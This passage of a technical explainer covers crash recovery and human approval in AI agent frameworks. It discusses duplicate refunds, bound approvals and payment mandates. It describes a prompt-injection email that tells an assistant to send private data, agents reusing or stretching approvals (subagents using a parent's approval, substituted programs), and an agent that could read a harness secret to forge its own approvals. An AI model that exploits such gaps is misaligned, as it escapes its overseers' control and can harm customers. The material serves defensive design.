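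CrewAI promised in an earlier version of its *Checkpointing* page that a run could "resume without re-running completed work". The wording has since changed, but CrewAI still promises there that completed tasks are skipped, and the page has no warning about outside effects. The promise may hold for crews, which are CrewAI's teams of agents, because Khan tested only flows, CrewAI's other kind of workflow. CrewAI's release notes go beyond version 1.15.17 and include a fix related to resuming, but it concerns the events CrewAI emits, not repeated work.

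According to the current CrewAI page, checkpoints don't save guardrails written as functions, which check a task's output, and these guardrails don't run after a restore. CrewAI warns about this when it writes the checkpoint. If the shop enforced its refund limit in such a function, a restored crew would continue without the limit unless the developer put it back.

LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows* is more explicit about repeats. Completed steps don't run again if the last snapshot includes them, but a step that was in progress starts over. The developer has to write the code that takes snapshots, and a crash loses all progress since the last one. The example workflow processes eight items at a time, so resuming after a crash can repeat up to eight of them. LlamaIndex describes this as wasted computation, which is fair when the steps only look up data, as they do in the example, but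 if they issued refunds, up to eight customers could be paid twice.

Microsoft Agent Framework saves a checkpoint once all the components in a round have finished. If one component pays a refund and the process crashes while another is still working, the latest checkpoint was saved before the refund.

### Two processes with one approval

Every test so far involved one process at a time. In a deployed system, a supervisor's answer may reach two processes because of a double click, a redelivered message or two workers picking up the same job. Nothing happened when Khan sent a repeated answer to LangGraph after the run had finished. But when two processes received the answer at the same time, both carried out the approved action in all ten trials, whether they shared an SQLite or a PostgreSQL database.

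The approved action was repeated more often when more processes resumed together. Khan ran 400 trials, each with one approval and between 2 and 16 processes. The action ran 2,628 times in total instead of 400. With 16 processes, it ran 16 times in every trial.

The duplicates occur because LangGraph doesn't mark an answer as used in the shared record until the approved node ends. While the node is running, the run is still recorded as waiting for an answer, so any other process that arrives can start the node too. A slower node leaves more time for duplicates. When the node took two seconds, four processes that arrived over a span of up to one second all carried out the action. The fault also occurred with processes on two separate machines.

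In the shop example, the number of refunds depends on where the idempotency key comes from. If the harness saved K1 before the pause, both processes load it and the payment service issues one refund. If the code creates a random key after the approval, each process creates its own and the customer gets $80. LangGraph's saved state records only one of the two runs, so the shop would find the extra payment only in the payment service's records.

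Even with K1, both processes have used the same approval. Khan counts that as a separate failure because the approval record is wrong, although the customer received the right amount. The same node could also send an email or update stock twice if those actions had no key.

Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it runs the node. A uniqueness rule lets only one claim succeed, much as it lets a payment service accept a key only once. In ten trials on each database, one process carried out the action and the other stopped before starting it. The repair also worked in all ten trials with two machines.

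Khan first put the claim where LangGraph saves the supervisor's answer. This failed because LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the node runs, so the losing process had already acted by the time its claim was rejected. The claim worked only when Khan moved it to the point where a process loads the saved state.

A drawback of this position is that someone who only looks at a waiting refund can use up its approval, because LangGraph uses the same operation to load a run for execution and to display it. Khan's package, REMIT, lets callers mark a request as inspection only, but the protection is off by default because existing programs don't mark their requests this way.

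An abandoned claim, like a key left "in progress" by a crash, needs a rule for when another process may take over. That process should send the refund under the original key, K1, because the claim doesn't show whether the payment went through.

LangChain's documentation on pauses doesn't discuss what happens when several processes answer the same pause. Until a framework documents protection against this, developers should assume that it allows duplicates.

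### Restored agents that write new requests

Khan left language models out of most tests to study the frameworks, but Zheng and colleagues included one. They ran the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and asked it to make a transfer through a simulated bank, which recognised repeats by a reference number. In ten trials, they restored the agent to a checkpoint just before a transfer that had already gone through, and it made a second transfer every time. In ten control runs without a restore, it never made a second transfer.

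The bank's duplicate check worked correctly, but the restored agent no longer had the first reference number, so it wrote a new one. The experiment is small, with one model and one kind of transfer, but the contrast is clear. A reference number assigned by the harness and saved in the checkpoint would have survived the restore.

A restore can also bring back a used approval. In a related test, the agent used a single-use approval token, then had it again after the restore, with no memory of the first use. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted the reused token in both trials, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. The supervisor's approval of the $40 refund needs such a list too, and it must be stored outside the agent's checkpoint so that a restore doesn't erase the record of the approval's use.

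Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of repeated or inconsistent tool effects from the communities around 12 agent frameworks and products. These include resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. The researchers found no framework that enforced exactly-once behaviour for tool calls. The reports vary, and one describes an undo feature in the code editor Cursor that reversed other agents' work, which isn't a duplicate. The survey shows that developers have met these problems in many products, but it doesn't measure how often any of them occurs.

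The proposed defence, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same as an old one, ACRFence would return the recorded result. If it differed in something important, such as the amount or the recipient, ACRFence would block it, show the agent the earlier call and require the agent to open a new branch explicitly. ACRFence would also warn the agent before the agent reused a spent approval.

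A repeated refund call with a new reason but the same charge and amount should return the original result, while a change from $40 to $45 should block the call. With this rule, as with Khan's requirement for a sign of intention, the system doesn't have to guess whether a changed call is a mistake or a new decision.

ACRFence's weak point is its use of a model to compare calls. A refund for the second lamp may look equivalent to the refund for the first, and a model that reads only the two calls can confuse them, as can a key computed from their contents. Zheng and colleagues didn't build ACRFence, so its error rate is unknown. They acknowledge that the model could misclassify calls and that an attacker could mislead it.

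### Journals, durable engines and the last gap

A *durable-execution engine* is designed to avoid much of this repetition. It stores the result of each completed step in a database. After a crash, it reruns the workflow's code but uses the stored results instead of repeating the completed steps. The code between steps must be deterministic so that it reaches the same steps in the same order. A model's output isn't deterministic, so each model call must be a recorded step.

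Developers can add such an engine to an existing agent framework. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs LangGraph nodes either as Temporal activities, which can have their own time limits and retry rules, or inside the workflow if they are deterministic. LlamaIndex offers a similar option with the engine DBOS, so developers don't need to write snapshot code.

Khan ran the pause-and-crash test on DBOS 2.27.0. After crashing while waiting for approval, DBOS recovered the run without repeating the first step. It followed a changed answer on a new branch and ignored a repeated answer after the run had finished. DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to process an answer, but this hardly matters when a supervisor may take an hour to reply.

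But DBOS had already stored the first step's result before that crash. A crash after the payment but before its result is stored is harder to handle. Khan notes that in this case Temporal, too, relies on an idempotency key supplied by the caller.

*Nexus* (2026), a paper by Nexilume Research about a platform for running agents in the cloud and on personal devices, tests both cases. Its agents carried out a six-stage job, and each stage added a record to an outside service. In the first experiment, a worker failed after the third stage's result was saved in a *journal*, a log of completed operations. Each run made six duplicate records without the journal and none with it. The journal added about 0.9 seconds to a run without a failure.

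In the second experiment, the agent crashed after the service had carried out the third stage but before the journal recorded it. Each setup had six runs:

| Setup | Duplicate effects in six runs |
|---|---|
| No journal | 18 |
| Journal stops at the uncertain stage, then the caller retries | 6 |
| Journal retries automatically | 6 |
| Journal retries automatically and the service recognises repeats | 0 |

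The 18 duplicates come to three per run, which matches the three stages already carried out. The journal prevented the first two stages from being repeated but not the third, because it had no record that the third had finished. Stopping to ask the caller didn't help either, because the caller retried. A pause for human judgement prevents a duplicate only if the person first finds out what happened.

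All 24 runs produced the correct final output, so checking the output would have missed every duplicate. The experiment is small and its service only added records, but the result depends on the order of events, not on a particular failure rate. In the refund example, the harness's journal can keep the earlier steps from running again. But if the crash comes after the refund and before its journal entry, only the payment service's record of K1 can stop a second $40 refund.

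## How an approval is tied to exact arguments

An idempotency key can't stop a $60 refund when the supervisor approved $40. A bound approval can, because it fixes the call's arguments.

### Approving a tool or approving a call

A looser approval would let the agent use the refund tool once, with any arguments. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare this kind of approval with one tied to exact arguments.

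In Dongol's example, an assistant repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that its user Alice has approved, and sends the reply. The assistant's memory also holds private data that the task never requires it to send. An attacker's email contains the instruction "send the private data", and the model may obey it at any time after reading it. The software that checks each call works in one of two ways:

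```
Tool approval    stored: yes or no
                 if yes, allow any Send and change it to no

Call approval    stored: the approved arguments, or nothing
                 allow Send only with those arguments, then clear them
```

With tool approval, the model can follow the attacker's instructions after Alice approves her reply but before the assistant sends it. Sending the private data uses up the approval, so the software then blocks Alice's reply. With call approval, the software blocks the attacker's call unless the private data is identical to the reply Alice approved.

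Dongol compares each system with a reference assistant that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. A system is secure if it doesn't let an attacker distinguish private values that the reference would keep indistinguishable. Tool approval fails this test. Call approval passes if the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages, because every approved reply eventually goes out and nothing else does. This holds whatever Send calls the injected instructions request, provided the model eventually stops obeying them. But call approval fails if the attacker can also see timing, because the injected copy is sent one step early when the private data equals the reply, which reveals the match.

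In the shop, call approval would stop the agent from using permission for a $40 refund to issue a $400 one. But the proof covers only data leaks, and it assumes that the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. The shop's agent chooses its calls as it goes, so a customer's message could influence the refund before the supervisor sees it. The supervisor still has to judge whether the arguments are right before approving them.

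### Building the record

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, gives a compact design for a bound approval. A program prepares the exact action, a person approves its digest, and the program checks the approval before acting. The approval also names the approver, expires after 15 minutes and contains a *nonce*, a random value that works only once. The version here adds the requester, the session and a message authentication code:

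```
prepare(tool, arguments, requester, session):
    fill in defaults and look up references
    action = {tool, arguments, requester, session, expiry}
    show action to the approver in canonical form

approve(action, approver):
    record = {digest: SHA256(canonical(action)),
              expiry: action.expiry, approver, nonce: new random value}
    code = HMAC(secret, canonical(record))
    save record and code

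execute(tool, arguments, requester, session, record, code):
    action = {tool, arguments, requester, session, record.expiry}
    stop unless code == HMAC(secret, canonical(record))
    stop unless now < record.expiry
    stop unless SHA256(canonical(action)) == record.digest
    stop unless record.nonce can be marked as used    # a single step
    carry out the call
```

The harness has to fill in defaults first, because the supervisor can't approve a value that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the refund tool emails the customer unless the call tells it not to. The model's call doesn't mention email, so the harness adds that setting. It also converts dollars to cents and replaces any reference such as "the latest charge" with the charge's number. The arguments in canonical form are then:

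```json
{"amount":4000,"charge":"ch_120","currency":"usd","notify_customer":true,"reason":"damaged item"}
```

Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing AI models, does something similar. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, Inspect converts the arguments to the types the tool expects before an approver sees them. The approver's copy includes default values inside structured arguments and any values that validation changed. Inspect then rebuilds the tool's input from the approved copy. If the copy can't be converted back to the same value, as with a password that prints as asterisks, the call fails.

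The approver may prefer a sentence such as "Refund $40.00 on charge ch_120 and email the customer" to raw data. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should generate that sentence from the canonical form. Inspect lets developers write custom displays for this purpose. If the display code fails during approval, Inspect rejects the call instead of showing the approver a fallback version.

Each part of the record prevents a different failure:

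| Part | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Tool | An approval for a $40 refund releases a $40 payment to a supplier |
| Arguments | The amount rises to $60, or the money comes from another charge |
| Requester | A different agent uses the approval |
| Session | The agent uses an approval from one customer's case in another |
| Expiry | An approval from Monday releases a refund on Friday |
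| Approver | The harness can't check whether that person may approve refunds |
| Nonce | One approval releases two identical refunds |
| Authentication code | Someone with access to the stored record replaces the digest |

If a tool's behaviour can change between the approval and the call, the tool field should include a version number or a digest of the tool's definition. A process must claim the nonce in a single step, so that two processes can't use the same approval at once.

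The authentication code is useful only if the agent can't read the secret. A coding agent that found the secret in the harness's configuration files could approve its own refunds. With HMAC, any program that can check approvals can also create them. With a digital signature, one party signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. This suits an approval that one company issues and another has to verify.

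### A $60 request on a $40 approval

Suppose the supervisor approves the refund above, and the harness saves a record with digest D1. The customer then complains about postage, and the model submits a refund for $60. The harness writes the new call in canonical form with `"amount":6000` and computes a different digest, D2. The authentication code is still valid because nobody has changed the record, and the approval hasn't expired. But D1 and D2 don't match, so the harness stops before it marks the nonce as used.

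The harness should now prepare a new action and ask the supervisor about $60. The lecture's rule is to "never silently stretch the old approval". A smaller request, such as $30, would also need a new approval because the supervisor approved an exact amount, not a maximum.

The harness should cancel the $40 approval when it requests approval for $60. Otherwise both approvals could be valid at the same time, and the customer could receive $100 for one broken lamp, even though each refund exactly matched its own approval record.

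### Equal refunds with different digests

A strict comparison can also block a refund that hasn't really changed:

| In the approved call | In the later call | How to avoid the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| `"amount":40` | `"amount":40.00` | Use one number format, preferably whole cents |
| `"amount":40` in dollars | `"amount":4000` in cents | Convert the units before approval |
| Amount before charge | Charge before amount | Sort the fields by name |
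| No email setting | `"notify_customer":true` | Fill in defaults before approval |

The JSON Canonicalization Scheme sets a standard field order and number format. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets agents buy things using signed records of a customer's consent. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* of the Universal Commerce Protocol, an online shopping standard that works with AP2, explains why these records need a canonical form. An ordinary web request goes straight to the server that checks its signature, so the server can check the original bytes. But a consent record may pass through several companies that each write the data out again, and someone may need to verify it months later.

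Under the scheme, $40 doesn't match 4,000 cents, and a missing setting doesn't match one set to true, even if true is the default. The harness therefore has to convert amounts to one unit and fill in defaults before applying the scheme. "Damaged item" and "item arrived broken" don't match either, so if the model rewords the reason after approval, the harness has to run the call it saved or ask the supervisor again.

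The opposite mistake, in which two programs read the same bytes differently, is more dangerous. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in one spending limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum to 100.50 for a limit in US dollars, and another sets it to 20000. Read as cents, 100.50 would limit a payment to about one dollar. If the supervisor's screen treated 4000 as cents and the payment tool treated it as dollars, the digests would still match, and the shop would try to refund $4,000 instead of $40.

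A false mismatch is harmless when it stops the call, but under some rules it lets the call through. Inspect's approval policies can match a call's arguments against text patterns, where 10 and 10.0 are different. Inspect also keeps the fields inside a structured argument in the order the model sent them. Suppose a policy sends refunds with an amount of "40" to a supervisor and has a final rule that approves everything else. A refund for 40.0 doesn't match the first rule, so Inspect approves it automatically. The final rule should send unrecognised refunds to a person or reject them.

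### Running a stored call or checking a returned one

The harness can save the proposed call on its own server while it waits for approval. The supervisor's browser then sends back only the approval's number and a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the harness runs the saved call, so a reworded request from the model can't affect the refund. This is the simpler choice when one system handles both approval and execution, provided the agent can't edit the saved call.

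Alternatively, the client can keep the call and send it back with the approval, much as the Model Context Protocol lets a client keep a server's saved state. The server then checks the authentication code and digest, and needs to store only the used nonces.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, pauses before a sensitive call and returns the tool's name and arguments for review, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. The developer records the decision in the run's state and resumes the run from that state. An ordinary approval applies only to that call's ID, so it doesn't cover a later call with a new ID.

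The JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* suggests keeping the state in a database or sending it along with the request. That state contains the approval decisions, and neither guide describes signing it. A developer who sends it through a client therefore needs to add an authentication code, or the client could change the saved decision. OpenAI's Python example saves the state to a local file, which an agent with a command-line tool might also be able to edit if it ran on the same machine.

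The open-source package ai-tool-guard takes the stored-call approach. According to its *Approval Workflows*, the package creates a token for each pending call. The token contains a random ID, a copy of the arguments and a SHA-256 digest of the tool's name and canonical arguments, and it expires after five minutes by default. The package keeps pending tokens in memory and builds the final call from the saved arguments.

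The documentation calls the token "signed", but its listed fields don't include a signature, a requester or a session. The listed steps also don't compare the digest with the final call, leaving that check to other systems, such as approval screens and logs. This can work inside one trusted program, but a server shouldn't accept such a token back from a client as proof of approval, because anyone who changed the arguments could compute a matching digest.

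Inspect uses a returned call when it connects to an outside agent that runs its own loop and lets that agent use tools on Inspect's side. Inspect runs such a tool only if the model proposed the call, only once per proposal, and only with the approved arguments. For the agent's other tools, Inspect passes the approved call to the agent, which runs it. The log then shows that Inspect allowed the call, not that the agent ran it.

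Approving a call's exact arguments may not determine its effect if the call runs a program. With one mode of OpenAI's Codex CLI, Inspect's approval rules apply to the command that starts a script but not to the individual tool calls the script makes. If the script decides the refund amount while it runs, approving the command doesn't fix that amount, so the refund tool needs its own check.

### When the approver changes the amount

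A supervisor may want to approve a refund but reduce it from $40 to $30. The harness should treat this as a new action, with its own canonical form and digest, and cancel the original. It should also save the model's proposal, the edited call and the name of the person who made the change, so that a later reader can see that the model proposed $40 and the supervisor changed it to the $30 that was refunded.

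Inspect records these versions separately. For tools that Inspect runs itself, the model's output contains the proposed call, the approval entry contains both the original and the modified call, and the tool's entry shows the arguments it ran with. An approver can change the arguments but not switch to another tool. If approval code alters the original call directly and then reports a plain approval, Inspect does not run the call. These rules apply to automated approvers, because Inspect's built-in screen for human approval doesn't let the reviewer edit a call.

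An edit must also give every argument in full. ai-tool-guard instead merges the approver's changes into the original arguments and records which fields changed. This is convenient for a simple change from 40 to 30, but the merge replaces structured arguments whole, so it can drop information. If the original amount were `{"value":40,"currency":"usd"}` and the approver supplied `{"value":30}`, the merged call would have no currency. A tool that filled in its own default might pay in the wrong currency. ai-tool-guard's digest also describes the call before the edit, so it can't serve as the digest of the call that runs.

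The tool's result should state the final amount. Otherwise the model sees its own request for $40 followed by a success message, and may tell the customer to expect $40.

### One-off approvals and standing rules

Approving every call takes time and, as UK AISI notes, can be tedious. A *standing rule* approves future calls that meet certain conditions. The lecture suggests choosing the control by the consequences of an action. An agent can read files automatically, while sending an email or publishing grades needs a person to approve the exact action, and deleting data may need two people. A refund is closest to the middle group, though a shop might reasonably allow small refunds without individual approval.

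A supervisor can easily misjudge how broad a rule is. In OpenAI's SDK, a supervisor can choose to "always approve" a tool, which covers all calls to that tool for the rest of the run, whatever their arguments, even if the application saves the run and resumes it later. A supervisor who chose this for a $40 refund would also have approved a later $400 refund in the same run. The SDK also lets developers write a function that decides from the arguments whether a call needs approval, so the shop could require approval for any refund above $40.

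Inspect's rules can also be broader than they look. A plain tool name matches every tool whose name begins with it, so a rule for `refund` would also cover `refund_all`. A rule that lists some arguments ignores the others, so one that only requires the currency to be US dollars allows any amount. Text patterns also work poorly for limiting numbers, since `4*` matches both 40 and 4000.

Even a correct limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If a rule allows refunds of up to *m* and the agent makes *n* of them, the shop can lose up to *nm*. A hundred refunds of $40 come to $4,000. A total budget *B* reduces the maximum loss to the smaller of *nm* and *B*, so a $1,000 budget would stop the agent after 25 of these refunds. The harness has to keep the running total in one place and check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, two refunds processed at the same time could both use the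 last $40.

AP2 offers rules of this kind for purchases. A customer can set a range for each payment, a total budget, the permitted sellers, and how often the agent may buy. The protocol recommends that this permission last only as long as the task requires. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), an article by Aashis Luitel, illustrates the danger of permission that lasts longer. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent still has access to the user's shopping account, which the user authorised weeks earlier, and the shop accepts the agent's order because it never receives the new instruction.

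### Payment authentication in European law

EU payment law already requires a form of bound approval. When a payer makes an electronic payment remotely, the law generally requires *strong customer authentication*, which uses at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, explains that the authentication must link the payment to a specific amount and payee, which is called *dynamic linking*.

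Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which covers strong customer authentication, requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. If a customer authenticates a $40 payment and the request changes to $60, the code no longer works. The provider must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen throughout the process.

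The rule covers payments that the payer starts, so it fits the customer's original $120 purchase better than the shop's refund. The required code also covers less than a full approval record would, because it includes the amount and payee but not what the customer is buying. An agent could replace two lamps with a $120 chair from the same shop without changing the amount or the payee.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the named payees. If nothing else protects the individual amounts, a batch that pays $40 to one person and $80 to another could have those amounts swapped without changing the total or the payees. An agent's approval for a batch of refunds should therefore cover the amount for each customer.

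### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

AP2 covers the contents of a purchase as well as its amount. AP2's *Glossary* includes dynamic linking among its terms, and the protocol extends the idea to agents through signed records called *mandates*. Suppose a customer's shopping agent had bought the lamps for $120. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes it, the purchase would go like this when the customer is present:

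1. The shop signs a checkout that lists the lamps and the price.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout.
3. A *trusted surface*, such as a secure approval screen, shows the mandates to the customer and obtains a signature. No language model may operate this screen.
4. The company that holds the customer's card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for the purchase.
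5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate against the checkout it signed, and then starts the payment.

If the agent tried to use the Payment Mandate for the $120 chair, the hashes would differ. Under UCP's rules, the shop also compares the items and totals in the returned mandate with its own current record, so it doesn't rely on the agent's copy alone.

If the customer won't be present for a purchase, they first sign *open* mandates that set limits on it and name the agent's public key. The agent later chooses a checkout and signs *closed* mandates for that exact purchase. The shop and the payment companies check that the closed mandates stay within the customer's limits. The mandates combine a standing rule with an exact record of each action, and that record is useful evidence even though nobody approved the specific purchase.

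An earlier study, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), examined replayed mandates and mandates used in the wrong context. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) write that the known replay attacks were against version 0.1 and that version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences. Under their security requirements for version 0.2, a closed mandate can authorise only one purchase, and an open mandate can authorise several only within its limits on frequency and total spending.

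Aviv and colleagues also found risks that a valid signature can't remove. Product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents can influence a purchase before anyone signs it. A false description might lead an agent to choose the wrong lamp within the customer's price limit, and the mandates would accurately record that choice. The researchers listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated those eight on a test system they built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. The tests therefore show that the attacks are possible under the protocol, but don't measure how often customers face them.

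### Proof of consent and liability for a loss

Mandates can help establish what the customer approved and what each company received, but AP2 doesn't cover how disputes are resolved. It also doesn't set rules for how long companies must keep the records or how a customer can retrieve them. In Stuff, Luitel makes the same criticism and adds that AP2 has no rule for who bears the loss.

US law may leave the customer with that loss. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a law firm, explains that the rules for electronic transfers from bank accounts presume a payment is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. For credit cards, a payment is authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin considers broad enough to arguably cover an agent that exceeded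 its limits. A record showing that the customer had authorised only $40 could therefore prove that the agent made a mistake when it spent $60, but the customer still might not get the other $20 back.

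## Where the action that ran differed from the one approved

Agent products have repeatedly run something other than what their users approved. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 security advisories, which are notices that describe a fault and name the version that fixes it. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on its users' machines. Two concern the code editor Cursor, and two concern Claude Code.

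Santos-Grueiro set the rules for inclusion before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a fixed version, an approval or standing rule, and a lasting effect outside what the approval or rule allowed. The rules excluded forged approvals and actions that ran with no approval at all. Santos-Grueiro also left out four advisories that were open to more than one reading.

Twelve of the 17 approvals never covered what ran. The other five went stale when something they depended on changed.

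| Mismatch | Advisories | What the fixes do |
|---|---|---|
| The approval screen left out some arguments | 2 | Show all the arguments |
| A different program or different arguments ran | 4 | Compare the exact command, or store more of it with a reusable approval |
| An approval for one folder, machine or set of environment settings covered another | 5 | Check that the place or settings match |
| A plugin came from a different version of its code | 1 | Compare the version with the approved one |
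| A script, program, folder link, configuration entry or policy changed after approval | 5 | Check that fact before running, or ask again |

GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes one of the five. An OpenClaw user could approve a command that ran a script, and the script could then change before the command ran. The approval still worked because the command's text was the same. MITRE (2025), in its public record of a Cursor fault, describes much the same problem with a tool server's configuration. Once a user had accepted a configuration entry, Cursor didn't ask again when the entry's contents changed.

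Vendors filed four of the five stale approvals under the standard category for time-of-check to time-of-use failures, but none of the other 12 cases. A developer who searched only that category would miss 13 of the 17.

Most of the fixes add a single fact to the check. OpenClaw's 13 fixes are spread over ten versions, from 2026.2.14 to 2026.8.1. One fix, described in the vulnerability database OSV, stopped an approved request from running with different environment settings by tying the approval to the command's arguments, folder, session and settings. OpenClaw did not tie reusable approvals to a folder until five months later, in version 2026.8.1. A developer who starts with a full approval record can avoid finding the missing fields one at a time.

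Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, tested released products directly and found that some applied an approval to changed arguments, while another rejected the change.

An advisory with a fix is good evidence that a fault existed, but it doesn't show how common the fault was. Nobody knows how many approvals these products handled correctly over the same period. OpenClaw's 13 advisories could mean that its approvals were weaker, that more people examined them, or that its developers published more of what they found. The count omits faults that vendors fixed without publishing an advisory, and the selection rules exclude unfixed faults. A confirmed fault may also affect few people. According to OSV's entry, most default single-operator setups don't rely on the affected approvals.

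### Mismatches without an attacker

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tried to measure how often an agent's actions differ from those approved when nobody is attacking it. Wang gave Claude Code ordinary jobs under rules that approved certain actions in advance. Each test environment also contained something the approval didn't cover, such as a file the approved command didn't name. In most tests, Wang counted a run as a mismatch if the agent's actions reached it without a new approval.

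Wang divides the mismatches into six classes and tested one of them in two ways, with 19 or 20 valid runs per test:

| Class | What counted as a mismatch | Runs with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started a process that read a file the approval didn't name | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 |
| Temporal | A rule from an earlier session released an action in a new one | 20 of 20 |
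| Tool, different tool | The agent reached the network with a command when only the web tool had approval | 0 of 19 |
| Tool, same name | An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 |
| Delegation | A subagent, started by the main agent to do part of the job, used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 |
| Semantic | The description of a command didn't name the file it touched | 2 of 20 |

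These counts depend on what an approval is supposed to cover. Wang wrote a policy for this without asking users what they had meant. Under the policy, an approval covers only the session and agent it was given to unless the settings explicitly extend it. But someone who chooses "always allow" may well want the rule to apply tomorrow, as the shop's supervisor might with a standing rule for small refunds. The temporal result therefore shows that Claude Code doesn't tie its saved rules to a session, which is a fault only if the user expected the rule to end with the session.

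The same-name result is harder to dispute, because nobody who approves a command that reads files expects it to write to one. In one run, the model reasoned that it shouldn't use its read permission to make a change and declined to do so, but the substituted program had already made the change during an approved read. The model's caution didn't help because neither the model nor the harness could see which program would run.

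The low semantic figure is only weakly reassuring, because Wang's test checked only whether the description mentioned the file's name. A description can name the right file and still mislead a reader about what will happen to it.

### The commit that included an extra file

The argument test concerned a *commit*. In the version-control program Git, this means saving a set of changes to a project's history, which is different from the commit of a refund. Git normally saves only the changes that a developer has selected, or *staged*. A project can have a *hook*, a script that Git runs automatically at a certain point.

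In Wang's test project, a hook staged every changed file before each commit. The project contained a source file and a file of scratch notes with an unstaged edit. The rule approved one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which doesn't mention either file. When the agent ran it, the hook staged the notes and Git committed them too.

This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% interval 26% to 66%). In eight of the nine, the agent ran exactly the approved command. In the ninth, it added a harmless status command to the end, and Claude Code allowed the combination.

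In ten of the other 11 runs, the agent tried a narrower commit, such as one limited to the source file, and Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match the approved command. In the eleventh, the agent never tried to commit. The hook added the extra notes file to every commit that went through, so the 45% mostly reflects how often the model chose the approved wording. The exact rule also blocked the more careful commits while allowing the ones that saved too much.

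A refund can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop's order system cancels the rest of an order after any refund. The supervisor approves $40 on the right charge, and the agent sends exactly that call. The customer gets the $40, but the system also cancels the second lamp, which had not yet shipped. Comparing the approved arguments with the final ones would show no difference.

### What the Approval Token caught

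Wang built a defence called the Approval Token, a bound approval protected by an HMAC. The HMAC covers seven values: the approver, the agent, the session, the tool, a digest of the arguments, the approval's scope and an expiry time. One program outside the model creates and stores the token, and a second checks it before each call. An earlier design omitted the agent and session, which would have let a subagent use the main agent's approval.

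In these tests, the digest for a standing rule such as "allow any test command" covered the text of the rule rather than the command's exact arguments, because the rule existed before anyone knew the exact command. The checking program then tested whether the command fell within the rule. If the rule named one exact command, the program required an exact match.

Wang evaluated the token by passing the recorded calls from 118 runs through the check:

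| Class | Mismatches without the token | Mismatches with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Temporal | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Argument | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Scope | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Semantic | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The replay also included the different-tool test, which had no mismatches to prevent, but left out the same-name test.

The token blocked every mismatch that involved a change of agent or session, because those changes appear in the fields it compares. It blocked nothing in the scope test and only one commit, which had an added status command. In the other cases, the recorded fields matched and only the effect differed. In a live run with the token active, the agent issued the exact approved commit, the token allowed it, and the scratch notes were committed as before.

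Claude Code's saved rules don't record a session, so Wang made up an identifier for the earlier session in the temporal test. The test shows that the token rejects a different session identifier, but Wang never recorded an approval in one real session and tried to use it in another.

Wang also ran three live tests each for delegation and session changes. The token blocked the action in all six, and none of the agents then finished its job. Wang didn't test whether the token could allow a legitimate handover while blocking an improper one. A shop would need that if, for example, one agent took over another's refund cases at the end of a shift. The prototype can only refuse such a call because it has no step for requesting a new approval.

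Wang's trial also didn't test whether an agent would find the prototype's secret and use it to forge a token. The secret is stored in a file that the agent's own user account can read, and the check doesn't cover Claude Code's file-reading tool.

### Approving effects as well as commands

Checking whether the project had changed since the approval wouldn't have caught the extra file either, because the hook was there before the approval. Wang suggests inspecting a project's hooks and scripts before asking for approval, so the person can see what the command will trigger. Wang didn't build this inspection.

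Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Agent Approval Laundering* and proved why it is needed. If two runs look identical to an approval rule but only one should go ahead, the rule can't guarantee the right decision for both. In the shop, two identical $40 refund calls might need different decisions because one would also cancel an order. The rule can't distinguish them unless somebody adds the cancellation to the information it uses.

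Researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened when the approved commands ran. They sorted effects into six broad kinds, such as starting a process, changing a file or using the network. Read literally, 40 records left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. General knowledge about each type of command reduced this to 17, and project files available before the decision reduced it to 13. In 11 runs of real public projects, the corresponding counts were 10, 2 and 0. One of these runs was a routine installation for Vite, a web development tool, in which the approved command also ran a setup script and wrote to a file.

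Zhang and colleagues then predicted effects for 17 workflows and added the predictions to the approval record. The number of effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3. But the policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in nine of these the run had no kind of effect beyond those the command already implied. A stricter rule for requesting approval would have reduced this to 7 of 18, but missed two of the seven cases in which the command alone left something out. A supervisor who gets an extra request for nearly every refund may stop reading the requests.

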